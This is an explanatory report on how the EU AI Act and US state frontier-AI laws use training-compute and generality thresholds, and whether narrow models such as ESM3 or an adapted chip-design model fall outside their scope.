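# Narrow AI Models Trained on Private Technical Data and the Reach of Frontier AI Oversight

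## What narrow private models are and how AI laws set their scope

A narrow AI model, or specialised model, is built or adapted for a single technical field, such as chip design, protein engineering or the running of a chemical plant. Many organisations make such models from private technical data: unpublished designs, code, test results and process logs. The laws that the European Union and three US states have passed to deal with the most serious risks from AI mostly cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Their heaviest duties apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computation. People disagree about whether this leaves a dangerous gap or draws a sensible boundary. Companies rarely describe their private engineering models in public, so much of the evidence comes from biology and chip design, where researchers have published more.

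### A chipmaker's model

A company that designs computer chips may have years of circuit descriptions, scripts for design software, bug reports and internal manuals. Its engineers may want a model that can answer questions about this material and write new scripts in the company's style. Nvidia described roughly this kind of system, ChipNeMo, in 2023. Such a company usually starts with a base model, which someone has already trained on general text. It often picks one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

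The company can then adapt the base model by several methods, alone or together. In continued pretraining, engineers train the model further on a large body of text or data from the one field, so that it learns the field's vocabulary and patterns. Fine-tuning is a shorter process in which engineers show the model examples of the task they want done, or reward it for outputs that pass a test. In retrieval, software searches the company's documents when an engineer asks a question and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, without changing the model's weights. The legal difference is considerable because continued pretraining and fine-tuning add to the amount of training a model has had, while retrieval does not.

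Developers train some specialised models from scratch rather than adapting a general base model. They often train biological AI models this way, using protein or DNA sequences, and the resulting models may never produce English text. The laws treat these models quite differently from an adapted chatbot.

### Training compute and its appeal to lawmakers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For the common type of language model in which every parameter (every weight) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), a short formula gives a fair estimate:

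C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward from the model's error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

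The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula and several worked examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A smaller model, with 600 million parameters, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts any method that should be accurate to within 30%.

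Suppose the chipmaker picks a base model with 13 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. By the formula, training the base model took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of internal records adds about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or one per cent of that. The ratio of compute equals the ratio of tokens because the parameter count is the same both times.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, sets out the case for using one. Compute is a number that developers can estimate before training begins and others can check afterwards. Nobody can train a model without it, and large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Compute has also tracked general capability. As developers increase compute,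 data and parameters together, a model's prediction error falls smoothly, and its ability at specific tasks tends to rise too, though less smoothly. For instance, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the skill appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute.

The same article acknowledges that compute thresholds have weaknesses. Fine-tuning can raise a model's capabilities with far less compute than the original training, and research it cites suggests that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. It recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The correlation between compute and capability comes from models trained on broad data, so it is much weaker evidence about what a small model can do in one field after training on records that nobody else holds.

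### The European Union's lines

The EU's AI Act places general-purpose models in two tiers. A model falls in the lower tier if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition gives a company little to measure, so the European Commission added an indicative test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Code counts as text, which matters for engineering models. A provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

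A model that passes the test is still not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be. The Commission's examples of models outside the category include one trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech and another trained with the same amount of compute to model weather patterns or physical systems.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, but only if it is general-purpose, so this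 power does not cover dangerous models that are too specialised to qualify.

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification, unless the base model carried systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply to the modified model.

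A developer who starts from existing weights should include the compute that produced them when calculating cumulative compute. But when a company modifies another company's model, the base model's compute mainly raises the threshold the modification must reach. The chipmaker has 20 billion tokens and would have to train on roughly 670 billion to reach a third of its base model's 2 trillion. If it had chosen the small model with 36 trillion training tokens, it would need 12 trillion. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a deliberate way to support innovation.

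The two calculations can also give different results. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total passes 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the company would not ordinarily count as a provider. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can also keep a developer below the compute thresholds, because the Commission does not require developers to count the compute that went into the larger model.

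These thresholds were still current in late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 FLOP as the indicative figure afterward, and Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) gave both figures as current in October. The Commission had listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

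### The state laws and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the term "frontier model" for any foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether on whole numbers or in floating point. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

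New York's legislature adopted California's definition almost word for word when it amended the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026. The amendment dropped an earlier clause that covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test. Both laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Illinois audit requirements follow a year later.

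The California and New York texts do not make clear when a base model's compute counts. Both include in a model's total the compute of "the original training run" and of any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model, but neither specifies whose training run that is. If the chipmaker fine-tuned another company's model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, counting that company's compute would put the adapted model over the threshold. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model, and the chipmaker would have used only a tiny fraction of it. This definition seems to exclude the chipmaker, although it could be read as referring to the total that includes the original run. The ambiguity does not matter for the 13-billion-parameter base model, because the threshold is more than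 600 times the combined total.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but add that foundation models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. This caveat concerns smaller and older general models, and the findings do not mention specialised ones. New York's law also excludes government agencies, which matters for defence work. It defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental body, so an agency that trains a model is not a frontier developer at any level of compute. Accredited universities in the state are also exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

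The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the first legal instrument with a compute threshold. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models above that threshold. The Center for Data Innovation points out that no model on the market had yet crossed it. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The drafters accepted that a model trained with a thousandth of the compute could still deserve attention because of its training data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and neither the EU nor the three states have adopted a separate threshold for any technical field.

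| Law | Line | Does a base model's compute count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP and generates language, or images or video from text (indicative) | For a modifier, only as the yardstick for the one-third rule | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | Yes, in the cumulative total; the one-third rule still decides whether a modifier is a provider | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
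| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Yes for the developer's own base model; unclear for another company's | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Same wording as California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Not compared here | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10^26 operations; above 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Not specified | Revoked January 2025 |

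### Three ways to fall outside

A specialised model can fall outside these laws because it was trained with too little compute, it is not general enough, or its maker never releases it.

Adapted language models usually fall outside these laws because adapting them takes too little compute. The chipmaker's model can probably still write ordinary prose and answer questions on many subjects, so the company would have trouble showing that it is narrow under the EU's test, which looks at what a model can do. The company doesn't need to show this, because adding only one per cent more compute does not make it a provider. The company that trained the base model keeps whatever duties it already had.

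Generality matters most for models trained from scratch on scientific data. The protein model ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the EU's indicative figure, but it generates proteins, not language. More compute alone would not bring such a model within the EU's tiers, and the state laws also require a broad data set and a design aimed at general output. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, so they could still apply to a narrow model used in critical infrastructure, for example. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives December 2027 as the earliest date for those rules.

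Keeping a model in-house is the least certain of the three. The EU AI Act's duties fall on those who place a model on the market, and the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. But the Commission treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that designs chips for sale could well meet that test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. In California, the transparency report is due only when a model is released to a third party, but large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. That duty begins above 10^26 FLOP, far more than the chipmaker has used to train any model.

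## The case for overseeing specialised models directly

Some researchers regard these exclusions as a serious mistake. They argue that a model's danger depends on what people can do with it, and that a narrow model with the right training data can do a great deal in its own field. The argument is most developed in biology. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI tools trained on biological data as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help at several steps in making a bioweapon. Halstead suggests in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) extend the argument from biology to national security as a whole.

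### How compute came to stand for danger

The "LLM Mirage" is Gupta and Reddie's name for the belief that AI's national security risks grow in proportion to the compute used to train frontier language models. They think the belief grew out of real research findings. Researchers at Baidu and later OpenAI found that performance improves predictably as developers enlarge models and their training data. Work on the Chinchilla models then showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens, so compute began to look like the limit on how good a model could be. Other researchers reported abilities that were absent from small models but appeared suddenly in large ones. This gave governments a reason to fear a particular threshold of scale and to try to keep rivals from crossing it.

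These findings were about broad, general performance. Gupta and Reddie object to how national security officials used them. The research supported the claim that compute is a bottleneck for anyone building a frontier model, and officials came to treat compute as a measure of how likely a model is to become a weapon. Ben Buchanan encouraged this in an influential 2020 paper, where he argued that compute gave the United States a lasting advantage because few places make advanced chips and governments can control their export. Compute also suited the agencies that had to enforce the rules, because officials can count chips, license shipments and inspect data centres but have no comparable way to measure what a buyer intends.

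US policy followed this reasoning from 2022. That year's export controls restricted chips by processing power and connection speed. The 2023 executive order cited chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber harms, but used training compute to decide which models it covered. In January 2025, a Commerce Department framework extended controls to the export of model weights, again mainly according to training compute. None of these measures defined the weaponisation it was meant to prevent, and Gupta and Reddie think this made them easy to abandon. Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. By their account, officials did not have to show in either case that the danger had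 decreased.

The last step of the argument is that dangerous systems can fall well below the compute threshold. A developer can build a system for a single task from carefully chosen data and run it on ordinary hardware, as the Ukrainian military does with some very small models. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with US export controls. But these are general models, so they show that compute thresholds become outdated and add little to the case for overseeing narrow models.

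The history also leaves out the 2023 order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, an awkward precedent because it already allowed for differences between fields.

### A definition based on effects

Gupta and Reddie want to replace the assumption about compute with a definition of AI weaponisation. Under their definition, a system is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a decisive asymmetric advantage in a conflict. It is also weaponised if it has an "objective immediate capability" to produce those effects, whatever its developer intended. In both cases, the system need only materially facilitate the effect, for example by cutting the skill, time or resources an attack requires.

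The definition includes capability because intent is hard to prove and a rule based on intent alone would do little to prevent harm. A system that can design new pathogens would count even if its developer wanted only to make medicines. Gupta and Reddie limit the definition to capabilities that are available immediately or after a trivial modification. In their example, a crop-monitoring model falls outside the definition because it would need substantial retraining before it could identify military targets.

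Gupta and Reddie disregard size when judging whether a model is a weapon because they borrow their approach from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Domestic laws often define a weapon by its mechanism, such as an explosive charge that expels a projectile. Humanitarian law focuses more on effects and use, and it requires states to review whether they could lawfully use a new weapon. A virus or a piece of code can therefore be a weapon, as can a small model that performs well at a highly dangerous task. A very large model need not count as one if it has benign uses and nobody can describe a credible way to misuse it. Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds but adjust them according to capability tests. Companies with large proprietary datasets intended for generative AI would have to supply a sample of their data for these tests.

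This proposal is narrower than general oversight of specialised models. The chipmaker's assistant, which answers questions about circuits and writes scripts, would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason as the crop model, but a model that a defence contractor trained on missile guidance tests might fall inside it. Many cases would depend on the word "trivial", and Gupta and Reddie do not say how much data, labour or compute a modification can take before it stops being trivial. The part about decisive advantage is also hard to apply, because they say it can cover logistics software but not routine commercial efficiencies, and an army and a shipping company might use much the same model.

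### ESM3 and the meaning of generality

The most detailed legal argument for direct oversight concerns ESM3, a protein model. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the EU's AI Act currently imposes no meaningful duties on the model's developer.

ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. During training, it learns to fill in hidden parts of this information. A scientist can then supply a fragment of a structure or some keywords for a function, and the model proposes the rest of the protein. The developer's own account, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, describes using the model to design a green fluorescent protein. Scientists made and tested 96 of the model's designs and found a dim one unlike any known protein. They had the model continue from that design, tested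 another 96, and found one about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins. Its sequence was only 58% identical to its closest known relative's.

Qureshi and colleagues worry that the same abilities could help someone design a biological weapon. They divide such an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and not validated by measurement. The legal analysis doesn't depend on the ratings being right, because the Act's heavier duties exist to make developers investigate risks of this kind.

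Those duties apply only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) of the Act requires such a model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into other systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last requirement, since other software can screen and rank the proteins it proposes. It is less clear whether it meets the other two. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that would fold into a given structure, and label a protein's functions. These are distinct tasks, but all concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough.

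The recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, don't settle whether a protein model such as ESM3 displays "significant generality". Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should be considered to display it. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But recital 99 lists generators of text, audio, images and video as typical examples, and doesn't mention proteins. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines left the term undefined.

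The language requirement in the guidelines' indicative test made it harder to argue that the Act covers ESM3. The European Commission justifies the requirement by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Qureshi and colleagues take "language" to mean human language, which seems right. They slightly overstate their case in saying that ESM3 receives no human-language input, because users can prompt it with function keywords, but handling a fixed set of keywords is very different from generating language.

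They also point to the Commission's example of an excluded model, one trained specifically for modelling "weather patterns or physical systems", and say that it closely matches ESM3. Their quotation omits a condition. The Commission says that such a model fails the indicative test if it cannot generate language, images or video, and that a narrow range of tasks would confirm the result. It does not address a model that can do many different things with physical systems. The Commission could therefore treat ESM3 as an exception for unusual versatility without amending the guidelines. It would have to accept that protein design and prediction amount to a wide range of tasks, and its remarks about language suggest that it would be reluctant to do so.

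Others have found the same difficulty in the Act. *Biological tools and the EU AI Act* (2025), by Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, examined biological tools more widely and was published before the guidelines. According to Qureshi and colleagues, it concluded that the framework does not easily accommodate foundation models specialised in one domain. CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025) summarises a later argument by Melissa Hopkins that the guidelines may leave a gap in the coverage of biological models, even though the Act emphasises biosecurity. But NTI's *Risky Business*, in a passage that treats the 2023 US order as still in force, counts biological design tools among the generative AI that the EU's rules cover. That was a reasonable reading of the Act's text, but it is much harder to defend now that the guidelines have tied generality to language.

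### Which ESM3 crosses the compute line

Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly say the smallest ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and so exceeds the EU's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP by an order of magnitude, which affects their argument. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters. The supplement to the journal version, Hayes et al. (2025), lists each size separately.

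| ESM3 version | Training tokens, counting repeats | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, open | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP | About 37 times lower | Anyone can download the weights |
| 7.7 billion parameters | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 FLOP | About 4 times lower | Through the developer's online service |
| 98.5 billion parameters | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | About 11 times higher | Through the developer's online service |

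For the open model, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which agrees with the supplement. A model of that size would have to process about 12 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues base their case on the open model, which is the easiest for a malicious person to copy and run. That model fails the Commission's test on compute as well as on language. The revoked US threshold for biological sequence data was also 10^23, so the open model and the middle one would have fallen below it too. If the open model is dangerous, this supports Gupta and Reddie's complaint about compute.

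The smallest version may be less useful than the largest. Although Qureshi and colleagues say that the core functionality is the same at every size, performance differs greatly. In one test, the developers asked the models to build proteins around atoms in specified positions. After further training for such tasks, the largest model solved about 66% of them within 128 attempts and the smallest about 19%.

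### Designation and the four remedies

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four ways to bring ESM3 and similar models under regulation. The quickest would be for the Commission to interpret Article 3(63) broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and then designate it as a model with systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b). For designation, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows that these include a model's parameters, data, training compute, and types of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues note that the annex lists biological sequences among these types, and infer that legislators had biological risks in mind.

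Even if the Commission accepted that ESM3 was general-purpose, Recital 111, in the text given by Mishcon de Reya, would allow designation only if the model had "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models above the compute threshold. Being the best protein model in the world does not obviously make ESM3 equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. The word "impact" gives more scope for designation, since a specialised model might endanger public health as much as a general one could. But the Commission would have to show this without a settled method. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report by its own Joint Research Centre on 480 biological AI systems, states that frameworks for assessing misuse potential are still being developed.

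The second remedy is to revise the guidelines, which the Commission can do alone. It could drop the language requirement, write an exemption from it, or add a test of generality within a specialised domain. On the corrected compute figures, dropping the language requirement but keeping the 10^23 FLOP threshold would cover only the largest ESM3 model. To reach the open model, the Commission would need a domain test without that threshold, or an exception to it. A developer could challenge any broad reading in court, because the definition in the Act would be unchanged.

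The third remedy would amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it was general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues consider this robust but slow. The Commission can update some of the rules without new legislation, but it cannot make this change. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages, it is responsible for updating the compute threshold as technology changes and can revise the criteria in Annex XIII. Neither article lets it change the definition of a general-purpose model.

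The fourth remedy relies on other EU laws. The EU could add the weights of biological models to its list of dual-use exports, or put rules for these models in the proposed Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues concede that export controls would do little about misuse inside the EU. They prefer to combine designation with revised guidelines.

### From a public protein model to private engineering data

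The closest engineering counterpart to ESM3 would be a model that a company trained from scratch on airflow simulations or sensor readings from chemical reactors. It might do many useful things in its field without producing language. The guidelines would probably exclude it, as they exclude ESM3, but a test of generality within a domain might include it.

The chipmaker's model already generates language, but it falls outside the rules because of the one-third test for modifications. Unless the EU also changed that test, the model would stay outside the rules even if the EU recognised generality within a field or let the Commission designate narrow models. The remedies for ESM3 therefore do little about private models that companies make by adapting someone else's language model.

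Secrecy is another difference, because a power to designate dangerous models is of little use for models that regulators have never heard of. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, published a paper about it and released the weights of the smallest version, so the Commission would know which model to designate and could examine it. But a company that uses a model only among its own engineers may publish nothing about it.

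ESM3 was also trained on databases of protein sequences and structures, not a company's unpublished records, so it cannot show that private engineering data makes a model dangerous. It does offer some evidence for a more basic part of Gupta and Reddie's argument, that data can change what a model can do when compute stays the same. Before releasing the open model, the developers filtered viral proteins out of its training data. Hayes et al. compared this model with a version trained on unfiltered data with the same compute. They used both to predict how mutations affect proteins, and measured how well the predictions correlated with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.28 without filtering and 0.17 with it, while for other proteins it hardly changed, at 0.46 and 0.45. Filtering had less effect on predictions of viral protein structure, where accuracy fell from 0.60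 to 0.56.

This comparison makes it plausible that adding rare data could give a model an ability that its training compute would not indicate. It also makes the open ESM3 a weaker example of danger, since its developers had removed some of the most worrying data. The comparison measures how accurate the predictions are, not whether anyone could do more harm with them.

For private engineering models, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the means they already had. An engineer with access to the chipmaker's model can often read many of the records it was trained on and has colleagues who understand them, so the model might add very little. It could add much more for an employee who can use the model but can't read the records, or for an outsider who steals the weights and has no experienced engineers to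 ask.

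## The case for leaving specialised models out of frontier rules

Many people accept that a specialised model could be dangerous but would still exempt it from frontier rules. Some think those rules are for finding general models whose abilities nobody can predict, and that covering many small technical models would make this harder. Others think the law should focus mainly on what people do with AI and on the materials they need to cause harm, since a model is only one input among many. The two arguments often appear together, but neither depends on the other.

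### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute only roughly predicts a general model's abilities, and those abilities only roughly predict danger, so compute predicts danger even less reliably. Danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a society can defend itself.

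Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger mostly inexpensive duties. A developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the required safeguards would depend on the results. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigates fully only if it does. They don't expect the threshold to catch every risk, and they say that most AI requirements should not depend on compute. For instance, rules against discrimination in hiring should depend on how an employer uses a model, and criminal law should apply whatever the model's size.

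They think it matters most to cover models larger than any that exist, since these could have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to compute thresholds but have a similar purpose. They think frontier rules should mainly, at least for now, help governments and the public understand risks that remain uncertain and disputed. Their proposal leaves out narrow systems. Regulators would learn little about such risks from a model that predicts wear in turbine blades, because its makers chose the task and know roughly what the model can do. An adapted language model like the chipmaker's is less predictable, but any surprising general abilities would probably come from its base model. Frontier rules already cover the base model's developer if that model is large enough.

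Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count. In the cases they knew of, it usually added about 1% to the original training compute, although one small robotics model took twice as much compute to fine-tune as to pretrain. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, but they doubt that a small model improved this way could overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. The chipmaker's base model took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so even a factor of 20 would make it equivalent to a model trained with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the estimates cover general methods of improvement, so they are of little use in judging what unpublished records could add in a single field.

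### Why the largest developers tend to be first

The case for watching the largest developers also depends on how abilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

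Efficiency gains let more people afford to train a model of a given performance (the access effect) and let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model than before (the performance effect). Suppose one developer spends $100 million on training, another spends $1 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. The smaller developer can now train a model that would previously have cost $10 million, while the larger one can train a model that would have cost $1 billion. After another tenfold improvement, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's original level, but the larger one is still far ahead.

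If better performance brings new abilities, including dangerous ones, the developers who spend the most will usually find them first, and others will reproduce them later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest developers should test their models carefully and share what they learn, so that governments can prepare before the abilities spread. Frontier rules would then also offer some protection against small models, because governments would learn early what those models may soon be able to do.

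This model is conceptual, and its graphs do not plot measured data. It treats spending on compute as the main difference between developers. But a company with decades of private test records has data that a frontier developer can't get by buying more chips, so it might reach an ability in its own field first. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in highly specialised models, though they expect most to appear in large general ones. They note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

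The leaders can also lose their advantage when a task has a performance ceiling. By the early 2000s, classifiers could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, so extra compute could improve them very little. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, further gains in efficiency only help others catch up. Narrow technical tasks seem more likely than general reasoning to have ceilings, so the largest developers' lead may be least secure in the specialised models under dispute.

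### Known hazards below the threshold

A compute threshold is meant to catch unknown dangers, so it can miss a known one. If regulators had good evidence that small models trained on missile tests were dangerous, it would make little sense to ignore them because they were trained with too little compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* makes this objection, arguing that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large general ones, or more. It suggests looking at a model's intended use and training data instead of compute, which could bring some specialised models under closer scrutiny.

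Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, but reply that other rules "partially" address this problem. They also consider compute thresholds for particular fields, which would require that compute track risk in the field and that the number of developers above the threshold be manageable. They doubt that specialised biological tools meet these conditions, because these tools depend much more on data quality than general models do and need only about a hundredth of the compute.

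In the same paper, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million in 2024. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $70,000, and the chipmaker's continued pretraining, which used 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, would have cost little more than $1,000. A compute threshold low enough to cover that work would therefore cover almost anyone who trains a language model.

This is a good reason not to use compute to find dangerous specialised models, but not a reason to leave them unregulated. The argument that other rules cover them only works where those rules exist. For example, no current frontier law has replaced the revoked US threshold for biological models.

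Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that makes it harder to treat frontier and specialised models separately. A developer might have a powerful AI agent that was not trained on unpublished data about biological threats, and a much weaker model that was trained on some of it. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but the combination could be. They use the example to argue for rules that apply to large AI companies. Those rules might still not cover an ordinary company that rents a frontier model and connects it to its own specialised model.

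### Regulating uses, materials and people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for putting safeguards outside the model. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. Someone planning to defraud a company's employees might use AI to collect personal details, choose targets and write a persuasive email. A model asked to write the email has no information showing whether it is for fraud or marketing. Against such fraud, Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where attackers must obtain materials and suppliers can screen orders. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

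They also think that governments can't keep capable AI in a few hands. Training methods are widely known, costs keep falling, and malicious people can ignore a licensing rule. A country that relies on such limits has little protection once they fail, for example if someone leaks a model's weights.

The argument about context is weaker for some specialised models. A general model lacks context partly because it can do so many things, but a model built to predict the potency of nerve agents has an obvious purpose. A rule covering that model would block few harmless uses. The argument about materials still applies, because an attacker would also need chemicals, equipment and skill.

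Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and raises different problems. Their essay therefore can't be used to decide how to treat a model that a defence agency trains on data from weapons tests. New York's frontier law excludes government agencies, so anyone who wants to leave defence models out of frontier rules needs a separate argument about what should cover them.

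Supporters of this approach differ in how far they would take it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in lighter rules for AI start-ups, compares models to hammers, since the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but doesn't dictate how to make hammers. Governments do regulate the manufacture of some dangerous products, including explosives, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a specialised model is more like a hammer or an explosive. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, complains that AI policy keeps regulating the wrong thing, and sees the latest dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, is more moderate, arguing that managing risks in the industries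 that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, a view that would be compatible with keeping every existing frontier rule.

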